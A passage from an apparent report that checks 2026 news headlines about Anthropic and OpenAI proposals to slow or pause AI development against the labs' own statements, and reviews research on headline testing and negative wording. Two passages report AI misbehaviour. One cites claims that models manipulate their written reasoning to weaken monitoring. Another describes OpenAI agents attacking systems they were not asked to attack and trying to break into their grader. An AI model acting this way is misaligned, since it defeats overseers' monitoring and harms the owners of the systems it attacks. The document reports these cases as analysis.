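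The four headlines were accurate about the promise, though two of them hinted at a cause they couldn't establish. In February reporters only had to notice that Anthropic had dropped something it had been calling a promise since 2023, which was easier than describing the new position on pausing that the company worded with several qualifications in June.

### OpenAI's proposal to slow down "when needed"

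On 8 June 2026, four days after Anthropic's post, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki (2026) propose an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risks. As The Decoder quoted them, it should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences can keep up.

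This is close to what Anthropic had just asked for and has the same purpose, but OpenAI mentioned only slowing, not pausing. Neither company asked anyone to slow down that week.

Yet the headlines in The Decoder and TechRadar left out OpenAI's proposal. Both led with Altman and Pachocki's remark that "entirely automating everything" was not the future they wanted. That remark was in the plan, so neither headline was false, but both were too weak as reports of OpenAI's views on holding back. Readers who saw only the headline wouldn't have learned that OpenAI had raised the subject.

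OpenAI's plan was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, so an editor could reasonably choose that for the headline. But most of Anthropic's post was also about something other than pausing, and several outlets still based their headlines on its closing paragraphs. Anthropic did write much more about the idea than the single clause The Decoder quoted from OpenAI, and it used the word "pause". With only two headlines about OpenAI's plan, it isn't possible to tell how much either difference mattered.

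The Decoder's article was better than its headline. It quoted the passage on slowing and pointed out that this fit poorly with one of OpenAI's three main goals, "Build an automated AI researcher". It also correctly described Anthropic as having called for "the option to pause".

### OpenAI's halted training and "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI did more than make a proposal. The newsletter The Rundown AI (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 26 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement-learning training, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at that time.

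"Paused" is the right word here because OpenAI had stopped some training, but the pause involved only one company and one kind of training. The headline "OpenAI pauses reinforcement-learning training" would be accurate, while "OpenAI pauses AI development" would be much too strong.

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) writes that he strongly expects the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and he doubts that developers can check their models well enough for that. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. OpenAI's main safeguard has therefore been to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger ones can do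 more without writing their reasoning out.

He doesn't conclude that everyone should stop. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for instance by securing computer systems. He would use increasingly automated research to improve safety methods, while coordinating to slow future development as needed until people can trust those methods. He also wants widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

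The essay makes one promise on OpenAI's behalf, that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means making models more capable, mainly by using more computing power. The promise doesn't depend on rivals stopping too, as Anthropic's June statement did, but OpenAI alone decides when withholding is needed. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its own policy before dropping the pause commitment.

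Pachocki's last paragraph has the lines that made news. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He writes that he would "expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety bars, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Fortune (2026) accurately wrote in its headline that Pachocki "hopes the industry slows down", keeping his verb and attributing the hope to him rather than to OpenAI. The distinction matters because Pachocki described withholding scaling as something OpenAI would do, but slowdowns as something he personally hoped for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted Pachocki's essay and called it important.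 That does not mean the company adopted everything in it as policy.

The Next Web's headline is slightly too strong. It leaves out "for much longer", so Pachocki's warning about the near future reads as an objection to what labs were doing that day. His remark left labs a little time to continue at full speed. Still, the headline correctly presents him as warning against continuing at that speed, and it doesn't mention a pause, so the error is far smaller than calling Anthropic's June post a demand for a freeze.

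Pachocki's essay doesn't say which labs would slow down, what would require them to, or who would check, a larger gap that The Rundown AI noticed. Favaro and Clark left much the same questions open in June. Yet neither Fortune nor The Next Web reported Pachocki's hope for slowdowns as a call for a pause. They had less reason to, since he writes about slowing development and never proposes pausing it.

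### Amodei's two essays

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, six days after Pachocki's essay. He put his main request in bold type: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought the time for a slowdown had come, a firmer position than that of Anthropic's June post, which said only that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible.

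Amodei gives two reasons for the change. One was that recursive self-improvement had made AI advance much faster since that summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they weren't asked to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

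His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

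Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Their presence doesn't slow anything down, but it would help others check any later promise to go slower. The limits on speed depended on other companies and governments.

"Slowdown" is therefore an accurate headline word for the September essay if the headline presents it as something Amodei wants. "Anthropic slows AI development" would be too strong, because the company hadn't yet committed to slowing its own work. "Pause" would be wrong whether presented as a wish or a fact, because Amodei expressly said that "pacing" did not mean halting training, and added that progress would "still seem fast". Readers couldn't correct that error by supplying missing conditions, which is how one could defend the June headlines.

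His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is harder to sum up in a headline. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. In the next sentence he writes that people still need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He suggests laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier.

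Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. He separately announced a pause in making new frontier models generally available until Anthropic's filters against misuse had improved.

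A headline writer could therefore choose between "Anthropic boss rejects AI pause" and "Anthropic delays next AI model over safety", and both would be true, but each would be incomplete without the other. "Anthropic pauses AI development" would be too strong, because the company delayed only one training run. Even in "Anthropic pauses training of its next model", "delays" would be slightly more accurate than "pauses", because pretraining hadn't begun.

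In the November essay, Amodei writes that he *continues* to think a pause undesirable, which suggests that he already thought so when eleven headlines described his company as asking for one. That supports the stricter reading of the June post, although Favaro and Clark wrote it and Amodei's view can't settle what they meant. His position also differs somewhat from theirs. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. A verified pause that included China would answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay the benefits he cites as another reason not to pause.

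He also writes in a parenthesis that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely. Unlike the June statement, this promise doesn't mention rivals. It is also much looser than the 2023 policy, which specified tests and safeguards, because it depends entirely on what the company believes. A headline about Amodei rejecting a pause would leave out this promise too, though that would matter less than leaving out the six-week delay.

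### How often "slowdown" was the right word

The verdicts below apply to published headlines for the first four cases, and to words a headline writer might choose for Amodei's essays.

| Case | What the lab did or proposed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Released a small version and held back the full model | WIRED, Gizmodo and Cockburn too strong; KSL accurate |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause alone | The Wall Street Journal, Semafor, Duffy and Eadicicco and Engadget accurate |
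| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Proposed a body that could slow development "when needed" | The Decoder and TechRadar too weak |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Paused one kind of training; its chief scientist hoped for slowdowns | Fortune accurate; The Next Web slightly too strong |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Asked for slower progress | "Slowdown" accurate; "pause" too strong |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rejected a general pause, asked for slower progress, delayed one model | "Slowdown" accurate for the request and "delay" for the model; "pause in AI development" too strong |

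Of the twelve published headlines, six were accurate, four were too strong and two were too weak. As a group, they were more accurate than the coverage of Anthropic's June post, but the sample is small and consists of headlines that happened to be easy to find. Among the errors, leaving out "for much longer" was minor, whereas "too dangerous to release" attributed to OpenAI a finding it had never made.

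None of the twelve headlines contains the word "pause", even though Anthropic had promised a pause in 2023. Newsrooms therefore did not always report a lab's restrained statement about holding back as a call for a pause. They did so in June 2026, when the lab's own text used the word "pause" with conditions that headline writers could leave out.

"Slowdown" correctly describes what the lab or its leaders proposed in four of the six cases, all since June 2026. For OpenAI's June plan, the word is accurate only with the condition "when needed", because Altman and Pachocki were describing something a future organisation could do. It fits better for Pachocki in September and Amodei in both essays, because they wanted slower progress without waiting for such an organisation to exist. It doesn't fit GPT-2, where OpenAI delayed a release, or Anthropic's 2023 policy, which called for training to stop.

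In these cases, "pause" correctly describes Anthropic's 2023 promise about its own training, OpenAI's halt to reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's hold on general releases in November, each of which concerns one company's own work. When the same companies or their leaders addressed the whole industry, they asked for slower progress or a way to bring it about, except in the June post, where Favaro and Clark wanted the whole world to have the option of a pause. Headline writers can avoid most of these errors by checking whose work would stop and whether anyone has stopped it. For example, "OpenAI pauses" was true of some of the company's training in August, but "OpenAI calls for a pause" would have been false of both its June plan and Pachocki's essay.

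## How the labs' own wording and interests contribute

Anthropic could have prevented some of the confusion in June 2026 by adding a sentence that said it wasn't asking anyone to pause now. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark never say this in the closing paragraphs of *When AI builds itself*, though they use the word "pause" seven times there, under the heading "What should we do?", where a reader expects recommendations.

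According to Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic's AI Pause Proposal* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson did say elsewhere that the company wasn't calling for a pause and wanted its leading competitors to have systems that would allow one. Even that article has "AI Pause Proposal" in its headline, and coverage of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter soon dropped the letter's disclaimer. A disclaimer therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate headline, but it gives editors something to check a headline against. Dario Amodei included a disclaimer in September when he wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

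### Sentences that come apart when quoted

Favaro and Clark approve of a slowdown in one sentence and raise a doubt about it in the next, which makes it easy to quote one without the other. The Internet Governance Project quoted the passage but replaced the second sentence with an ellipsis, omitting the warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if careless developers caught up.

Cal Newport, a computer science professor, does the reverse. In an essay that TagTeam excerpts, he agrees that Anthropic isn't proposing a pause, but he treats the doubt as the main message. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will have "no choice" but to go at full speed as long as the least cautious developers do. Favaro and Clark didn't write that either. They warned about a slowdown that lets others catch up, then discussed how to arrange one that wouldn't.

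Reporters can also easily leave out the opening words "if it were possible", as Outlook Business did when it reported that Favaro and Clark "urge a temporary slowdown".

The sentence about Anthropic's own training is even harder to shorten accurately, because it has an "if" on each side of the main clause, one about verification systems and one about rivals. A reporter with room for only half the sentence has to drop one of these conditions, and dropping either makes the company sound more ready to stop than it is.

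The phrase "We expect that we would" causes a different problem, because reporters need a verb for what the company is doing. "Expects" is accurate, while "pledges" is too strong and "may" is too weak. But "expects" reads oddly, since people usually expect things they don't control, and Anthropic decides whether it pauses. Favaro and Clark had a fair reason to hedge, as they couldn't know what the verification systems would look like. But the easiest way to handle such a sentence is to leave it out, as four of the June articles did.

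They could have written something like: "We are not asking any lab to pause today. We want a reliable way to check whether labs have paused. If one existed and our rivals stopped, we would probably stop too." This version leaves out the choice between slowing and pausing, but a reporter could quote any sentence alone without misleading anyone.

The original wording made the mistake easy, but a careful editor could still avoid it, as the accurate headlines from Chan and O'Brien and The Irish Times (2026) show. Quartz reported that Anthropic had "stopped short of calling for an immediate unilateral pause". The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *The architecture of a pause*, quoted the passage about the option on the day it appeared and thought it might be the company's "crispest" statement of this kind so far.

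### Clark's brake pedal

Clark put the idea more simply when he spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN on the evening of 4 June (CNN, 2026, transcript). Cooper read out the sentence about the option and summarised the post's main doubt and conditions. He then asked what slowing down would look like in practice and how Anthropic would convince its competitors.

Clark began by saying that Anthropic had built "amazingly powerful technology" and was going to keep building it. He compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and added that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option". He said a brake would let the labs ease off and concentrate on bringing their existing scientific advances to the world. To get one, he said, "you start by saying that this is something that you might want". Clark wanted the labs to be able to slow down but was not yet calling on them to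 do it, which is also the post's position.

He used the same comparison on the BBC programme Newsnight. Islam and Hays, in *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, report that he called for "the ability to slow" AI but didn't outline how to build the brake. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not said they would pause their own research. Anthropic's post doesn't say this plainly. In a BBC clip transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Jack Clark on AI safety*, Clark says Anthropic wants to do "some of the work required to build that brake pedal". This offer is modest and close to the research the post promises.

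The BBC changed the headline on Islam and Hays's article. An earlier copy of the page is titled *AI needs a 'brake pedal', warns Anthropic co-founder*, which fits the interview well. The later headline reads like a quotation, but it doesn't appear in any of Clark's remarks quoted in the article. Whoever wrote it seems to have turned two parts of the opening sentence into a demand to stop something. Those parts are the ability to slow AI down and the warning that AI could soon develop without human input. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists both headlines for the same web address, with the later one worded slightly differently.

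The BBC podcast The Interview made a smaller change. Its episode *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026) has the subtitle "put brakes on AI", but in the quotation directly below it, Clark says that Anthropic wants to *build* the brake so that people have an option.

Clark's comparison to a car brake is partly to blame. Few people would stay in a moving car that had no brake, so a listener could reasonably conclude that AI development should stop until it has one. Clark's plan was to continue development while somebody builds it. Drivers also brake on every journey. The emergency stop button on a factory machine would have been a closer comparison, because people install it in advance and hope never to press it.

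### Is the vagueness deliberate?

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence (AI more competent than humans in all areas), agrees that Anthropic didn't call for a pause but blames the company for the confusion. It says Anthropic and OpenAI have both used two public-relations tactics for years. The first is to acknowledge risks and promise benefits without going into specifics, so that they can later deny having meant anything in particular. The second is to address two audiences at once, so that worried employees, politicians and members of the public hear concern, while investors and technology enthusiasts hear that the work will continue. In ControlAI's view, each group then thinks the company is partly on its side, and the company doesn't have to change course.

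ControlAI's evidence is mostly about executives who took different positions at different times. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's lead over China. Two years before the June post, Amodei had called pausing AI the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position". These examples show that the companies' public positions, or at least their emphasis, have shifted, but not that Favaro and Clark chose unclear words on purpose. An early draft or an internal message might show that, but ControlAI cites no such evidence.

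Online commenters raised several objections to the article. One argued that an option to pause is a clear and reasonable goal, and that other people confusing it with a pause doesn't make it vague. On this view, ControlAI's real disagreement with Anthropic is about how dangerous AI is. People who expect AI to go well with the right precautions will want those precautions to include a working way to pause, but will think that pausing now would give up enormous benefits, while people who expect a catastrophe will see a request for the option as a way to put off the pause they think the world needs.

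Another commenter pointed out that ControlAI quotes the post only twice to support its charge of vagueness, even though Favaro and Clark explain at some length how competition limits what one lab can do. Competition and honest uncertainty could then explain the conditions without any plan to mislead. This is a good defence of the conditions but a weaker one of the gaps, because competition doesn't explain why Favaro and Clark never say which developers count as near the frontier, or why they left out the sentence the spokesperson gave Business Insider.

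ControlAI also overstated its case when it wrote that the companies make "no concrete commitments". Anthropic had promised to organise talks on coordination and publish the results, though a commenter who pointed this out admitted that the promise was much weaker than a commitment to pause.

If Anthropic was trying to please opposed audiences, it did badly. Business Insider collected the reactions of nine people, seven of whom criticised or mocked the company. Of the other two, the former senator Mitt Romney used the news to call for AI safeguards, and Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was sceptical but thought a pause less far-fetched than before. Business Insider may have picked the sharpest comments, and Anthropic could still have been trying to please everyone even though it failed.

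ControlAI also predicted that Amodei might become less outspoken against a pause and that the companies' actions would hardly change. Amodei rejected a general pause in November, which contradicts the first prediction. The second is harder to judge. OpenAI has since halted some of its training and Anthropic has delayed a model, but a six-week delay is a small change for a company that ControlAI accuses of pursuing superintelligence at full speed.

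### What ControlAI left out of the interview

ControlAI used Clark's CNN appearance as evidence that he avoids hard questions. A commenter objected that ControlAI had cut his answers short, and CNN's transcript largely supports the objection.

| Moment in the interview | CNN's transcript | ControlAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper's question about slowing down | Does Anthropic want the industry to "come up with a way to" slow or temporarily pause? | Does Anthropic want the industry to slow or pause? |
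| Clark's answer | Anthropic will keep building, but the industry has no brake and may want one | Anthropic will keep building |
| Clark's answer about the danger | AI systems are like new colleagues whom nobody can trust yet, and people have to keep control of them | AI systems are like new colleagues, and people have to verify and trust them |

ControlAI made the mistake it had criticised in the headlines when it retold Cooper's question. Cooper asked about finding a way to slow down, but ControlAI reported a question about slowing down. This makes "We're going to keep building it" sound like a refusal, although Clark went on to explain why he wanted a brake.

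ControlAI also wrote that Clark "sidestepped" the scenario in which people lose control of AI. Clark did move away from Cooper's example of films in which machines kill their creators, and talked about working out whether new colleagues are trustworthy. But he finished by asking how anyone could "maintain control over" fleets of AI scientists larger and faster than any before. Isidore's written story for CNN left out the part about colleagues, so Clark's remark that the films were "not lost on us" led straight to his question about control. Readers of ControlAI would think Clark evasive, while Isidore's readers would think him more alarmed than he sounded in the full answer.

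ControlAI is still right that Clark promised very little. Even in his full answer, he gave no date for building a brake and no rule for when to use it.

### The planned share sale

On 1 June, three days before the post, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an early step towards an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public). It had not yet set a price or a number of shares. Quartz reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion. Scherer (2026) notes in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* that the company filed its public registration statement in late October, and by 23 November Fortune was reporting how much Anthropic's staff had made from the sale. None of this shows whether the sale influenced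 what Favaro and Clark wrote or when Anthropic published it.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, called Anthropic's post an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric — perfectly timed for the IPO", and wrote that the company wanted people to talk about an option it didn't plan to take. Futurism also quotes his complaint that the post was a "bait and switch" because it frightens readers with the loss of human control, while its evidence shows only faster coding.

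News reports often mention Marcus together with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, but Sacks's complaint in June was about hypocrisy. He wrote that a lab which compares its technology to nuclear weapons and then races ahead is inviting the government to nationalise it. "In other words, you want the government to save us from… you," he added. His remarks, as quoted by Business Insider, don't mention the share sale.

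Some reporters mentioned the two events together and left readers to draw the connection. Fortune (2026) wrote that "just as" the lab prepares to go public, "it's also urging an industrywide pause". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the "call for a pause" came days after the filing, and that sceptics could see such warnings as business strategy. It quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake on AI development would work or whether it had exaggerated what its systems can do.

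Other critics thought that Anthropic would benefit from a pause. Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on X that it was "very convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo". Futurism argued that stopping now would cement Anthropic's dominance. Both arguments depend on the headlines' misstatement, and both conflict with Marcus's charge that the company doesn't want a pause at all. A weaker version holds under the correct reading, since an option to pause is most valuable to whichever lab is ahead when the others agree to use it.

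Islam and Hays report that Clark, responding to the charge of marketing, said Anthropic was not trying to improve its reputation with paying customers and that he simply wanted to "tell the world what we're seeing inside these companies". His denial is weak evidence because he is an interested party, and, as they report it, it addresses customers but not investors.

There is better evidence that such warnings can hinder a share sale. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic asking it to "pause" its offering. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) quotes his reason, Anthropic's own admission that AI progress "may now exceed society's capacity to understand and control the resulting systems". Amodei had published his September essay by then, so the letter wasn't a response to the June post alone. In June, the technology journalist Tae Kim had already listed Anthropic's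 scaremongering among the reasons that growth stocks were taking a "breather". Complaints about scaring investors make it hard to be sure that the warnings are a sales pitch.

The sale went ahead anyway, and most of the June post would have appealed to investors. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the post helped sell shares, figures like these probably helped more than the paragraphs about pausing.

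### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made his accusation about regulation well before the share sale. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported it on 14 October 2025, almost eight months before the filing. Sacks, then in the White House, was replying to a post by Clark when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Since Sacks was already complaining about Anthropic's warnings in October, the company can't have started issuing them merely to accompany the June filing, though it could still have timed one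 of them to suit the sale.

Fear of AI supposedly leads governments to pass strict rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Kylan Gibbs, who runs the AI company Inworld, told Business Insider that officials also turn first to whoever warned them, which gives that company a chance to shape the rules. Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, suspected that the target was open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that if people are frightened enough, governments will forbid such models and leave the market to "trusted developers".

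When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei's examples included exemptions for companies with revenue or training costs below a set level. Amodei also said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models. Kahn largely sides with Amodei but concedes that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do.

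The exemptions are a good answer for small start-ups, but they do less for a company that is just big enough to fall under the rules and has far fewer lawyers than Anthropic. Anthropic itself may not be comfortable with regulation in general. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, found signs in its October share-sale papers that it was worried about its own regulatory future. But a company can support some rules and fear others, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

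Sacks has been less sure of Anthropic's motive than his slogan suggests. In March 2026 he again objected to what he called the company's "regulatory capture strategy", but MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported that he thought Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors. That would be a much milder accusation than using fear to get rid of rivals, because Anthropic would sincerely believe in the policy Sacks opposes.

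## Why newsrooms write such headlines

Editors working from the same five paragraphs in June 2026 wrote very different headlines, some of them wrong. Research on headlines gives only limited support to the common explanation that exaggeration gets clicks, and in at least one of the June stories the article contained the same mistake as the headline.

### Who writes the headline

Reporters usually don't make the final decision on their headlines. Henry (2026), a former New York Times staff member, describes the process there in *Why The New York Times (and Others) Changes Headlines So Often*. The reporter may propose a headline when filing the story. The story's editor and that editor's manager then choose one they think will convey the point and attract readers. At PCMag, where Henry works now, the staff is much smaller and the reporter often gets a say.

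A story at a large outlet can also have different headlines on the article page, the homepage, the app, search engines and social media, and the staff can change any of them without changing the others. Henry writes that reporters sometimes hate the result and have to argue for changing it back. The reporter named on a story therefore may not have written its headline.

Henry defends changing headlines after publication. An automated account called nytdiff posts the Times's changes on social media, and readers notice the worst ones. Henry says that for each of those, dozens of small changes clarify a story or add new information. So it was not unusual that Reuters and the BBC apparently changed their headlines on Anthropic in June, although both later versions were further from what the company had said.

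Reporters and editors also had little time. Wheatley's SiliconANGLE story is time-stamped 7:39 p.m. Eastern on 4 June, the day Anthropic published its post. By then Wheatley had gone through the post, which is several thousand words long, and had comments from two analysts. Nolan's Fortune story is time-stamped 10:27 the next morning. Both headlines report a plain call for a pause, so an extra night didn't prevent the mistake.

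### What disappears when a sentence gets shorter

The sentence in Anthropic's post about the option to pause, which most news stories quoted, has 37 words and 213 characters. Upworthy, a website famous for its catchy headlines, mentions 90 characters as the length of a headline, which is less than half as long. The invented headlines below shorten the sentence step by step.

| Invented headline | Characters | What the editor has removed |
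|---|---|---|
| Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development | 100 | The reason for wanting the option |
| Anthropic says the world should have the option to pause AI development | 71 | "Slow", "temporarily" and "frontier" |
| Anthropic says the world should be able to pause AI | 51 | "Development" |
| Anthropic says the world should pause AI | 40 | The option |
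| Anthropic calls for AI pause | 28 | "The world should" |

The headlines leave out detail from the start, but they represent the post fairly until the editor cuts "be able to". The cut saves 11 characters, counting spaces, but changes support for having the option to pause into support for a pause.

Those words are tempting to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without them, as it is without "temporarily" or most clauses that begin with "if". Modal verbs such as "could" and "may" are almost as easy to cut, since "AI could escape control" needs only a small change to become "AI escapes control". But a headline about Anthropic and a pause needs the words "Anthropic" and "pause". An editor short of space will therefore tend to remove the conditions and the uncertainty before the names and the main nouns.

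The June headlines had enough room to be accurate, though. The 51-character version in the table is as long as The Straits Times's headline, in which Anthropic calls for a "global freeze". Wheatley's headline has 77 characters. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026), which a Canadian business site published on 5 June, has 74 and is accurate because it includes the word "Mechanism".

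The Associated Press headline by Chan and O'Brien has 92 characters, so an outlet with a limit of 90 would have had to trim it. The easiest cut is "if risks grow" at the end. This would do no harm, because Anthropic never set that condition and the important words, "coordination to allow for", are in the middle.

### Testing headlines on readers

Some newsrooms use readers' clicks to choose between headlines, without telling the readers. In an A/B test, software shows visitors different headlines for the same story and counts the clicks on each. *Breaking the Black Box*, an older ProPublica report, describes the system at the New York Post, which showed two to five headlines at random until one proved the most popular. Remy Stern, then the paper's chief digital officer, said editors used to think "they knew what people wanted to read". The New York Times gave headline testing to a two-person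 team in April 2016, according to Digiday's *The New York Times is experimenting with mobile-specific headlines*. One headline written for phone readers helped increase clicks on phones by 26%.

Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, explain how The Washington Post tested headlines. An editor entered two or more headlines, and Chartbeat's software assigned each visitor one of them, which the visitor saw throughout the test. The software used Thompson sampling, which shows a headline more often as evidence grows that it is the best one. Once one headline was winning with 95% confidence, the software showed it to everyone. If no headline had reached that threshold after 20 minutes, the software ended the test and picked the one with the highest click-through rate, the share of people shown a headline who click on it.

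Headline-testing software can't compare a headline with the lab's post. If an editor enters one headline with "pause" and another with "option to pause", the software will select the more popular one, whether or not it is true. Testing can therefore spread a false headline to more readers, but someone in the newsroom has to write it first.

### Do negative headlines get more clicks?

The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, which ran thousands of such tests and later gave the results to researchers. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed tests from January 2013 to April 2015 in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). They had to register their hypotheses and methods, based on a smaller sample, before seeing the main data, which made it harder to search for a striking result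 afterwards.

Robertson and colleagues started with 22,743 tests in the main data and removed those that didn't compare different headlines. That left 12,448 tests, with 53,699 headlines, about 205 million views and almost 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary, then estimated how the share of each related to clicks. Comparing headlines for the same story let them separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

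In an average headline of about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These percentages are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39%, so a negative word would add about 32 clicks to the roughly 1,390 expected from 100,000 views. Negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, which are probably the most similar to stories about AI policy.

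An editor would hardly be able to notice an effect this small. By a standard rule of thumb, a newsroom would have to show each of two headlines about two million times to have a good chance of detecting it in a single test. The average headline in Robertson and colleagues' analysis had about 3,800 views. Differences between whole headlines could be much larger. In one test of four headlines for a story about cannabis, 0.94% of people clicked on the best and 0.58% on the worst, though some of that gap may be due to chance.

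Robertson and colleagues also looked at particular emotions, and those results fit the June headlines poorly. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Anger had no clear effect. If the fear result held for news about AI, adding "before humans lose control" to a headline might have reduced clicks.

Fear may still help a story spread. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, and that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the effect described in its title, though the size of the effect varied by news site and platform. An editor who wants a story to be shared on social media therefore has a reason to prefer a frightening headline, even if it brings no more clicks on the homepage.

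### How well the result has held up

After Robertson and colleagues published their study, researchers found a fault in Upworthy's data. In some tests, the headlines had suspiciously unequal numbers of views. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, thinks the likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Instead of assigning each visitor a headline at random, it may have shown everyone the same one until the stored copy expired, then switched to another. People who visited at different times of day would then have seen different headlines, so a difference in clicks could have come from the time of day instead of the wording.

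The problem affected tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014. In a formal correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that up to 7,004 tests were affected, or 22% of the archive. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both of the study's main results with the original method, then replaced the dictionary with two large language models that classified whole headlines as positive or negative. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer.

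*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) further analysed Upworthy's tests and found that negative language raised clicks by 4.3%. When a headline also mentioned a group that people identify with, the increase was 9.9%. Negative headlines about a rival group raised clicks the most, by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative headlines about the reader's own group. These results might encourage an editor to present AI safety as a fight between two camps, but they offer little guidance on whether to leave out a condition.

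All of these results come from one website, Upworthy, which stopped running the tests more than ten years ago. Its headlines also got fewer clicks over time, perhaps because readers had grown tired of the style.

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, however, covers a larger and more varied set of headline tests, more than 150,000 from 398 news platforms worldwide, and finds no average effect of negative language. Such language helped on some sites and hurt on others. In five experiments with 8,369 participants, the effect depended on what people wanted from the news. Those looking for credible information tended to suspect that negative headlines were manipulative, and were less interested in reading the story. Negative language could make a story more appealing to people looking for enjoyment. According to an earlier summary of the paper, negative headlines put off readers who wanted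 credible information even on topics that matter to society.

The newer result deserves more weight than Upworthy's for newsrooms in 2026, because it covers hundreds of sites rather than one that specialised in viral stories. An outlet such as Reuters presumably has many readers who want credible information, and those readers are the most likely to be put off by a negative headline.

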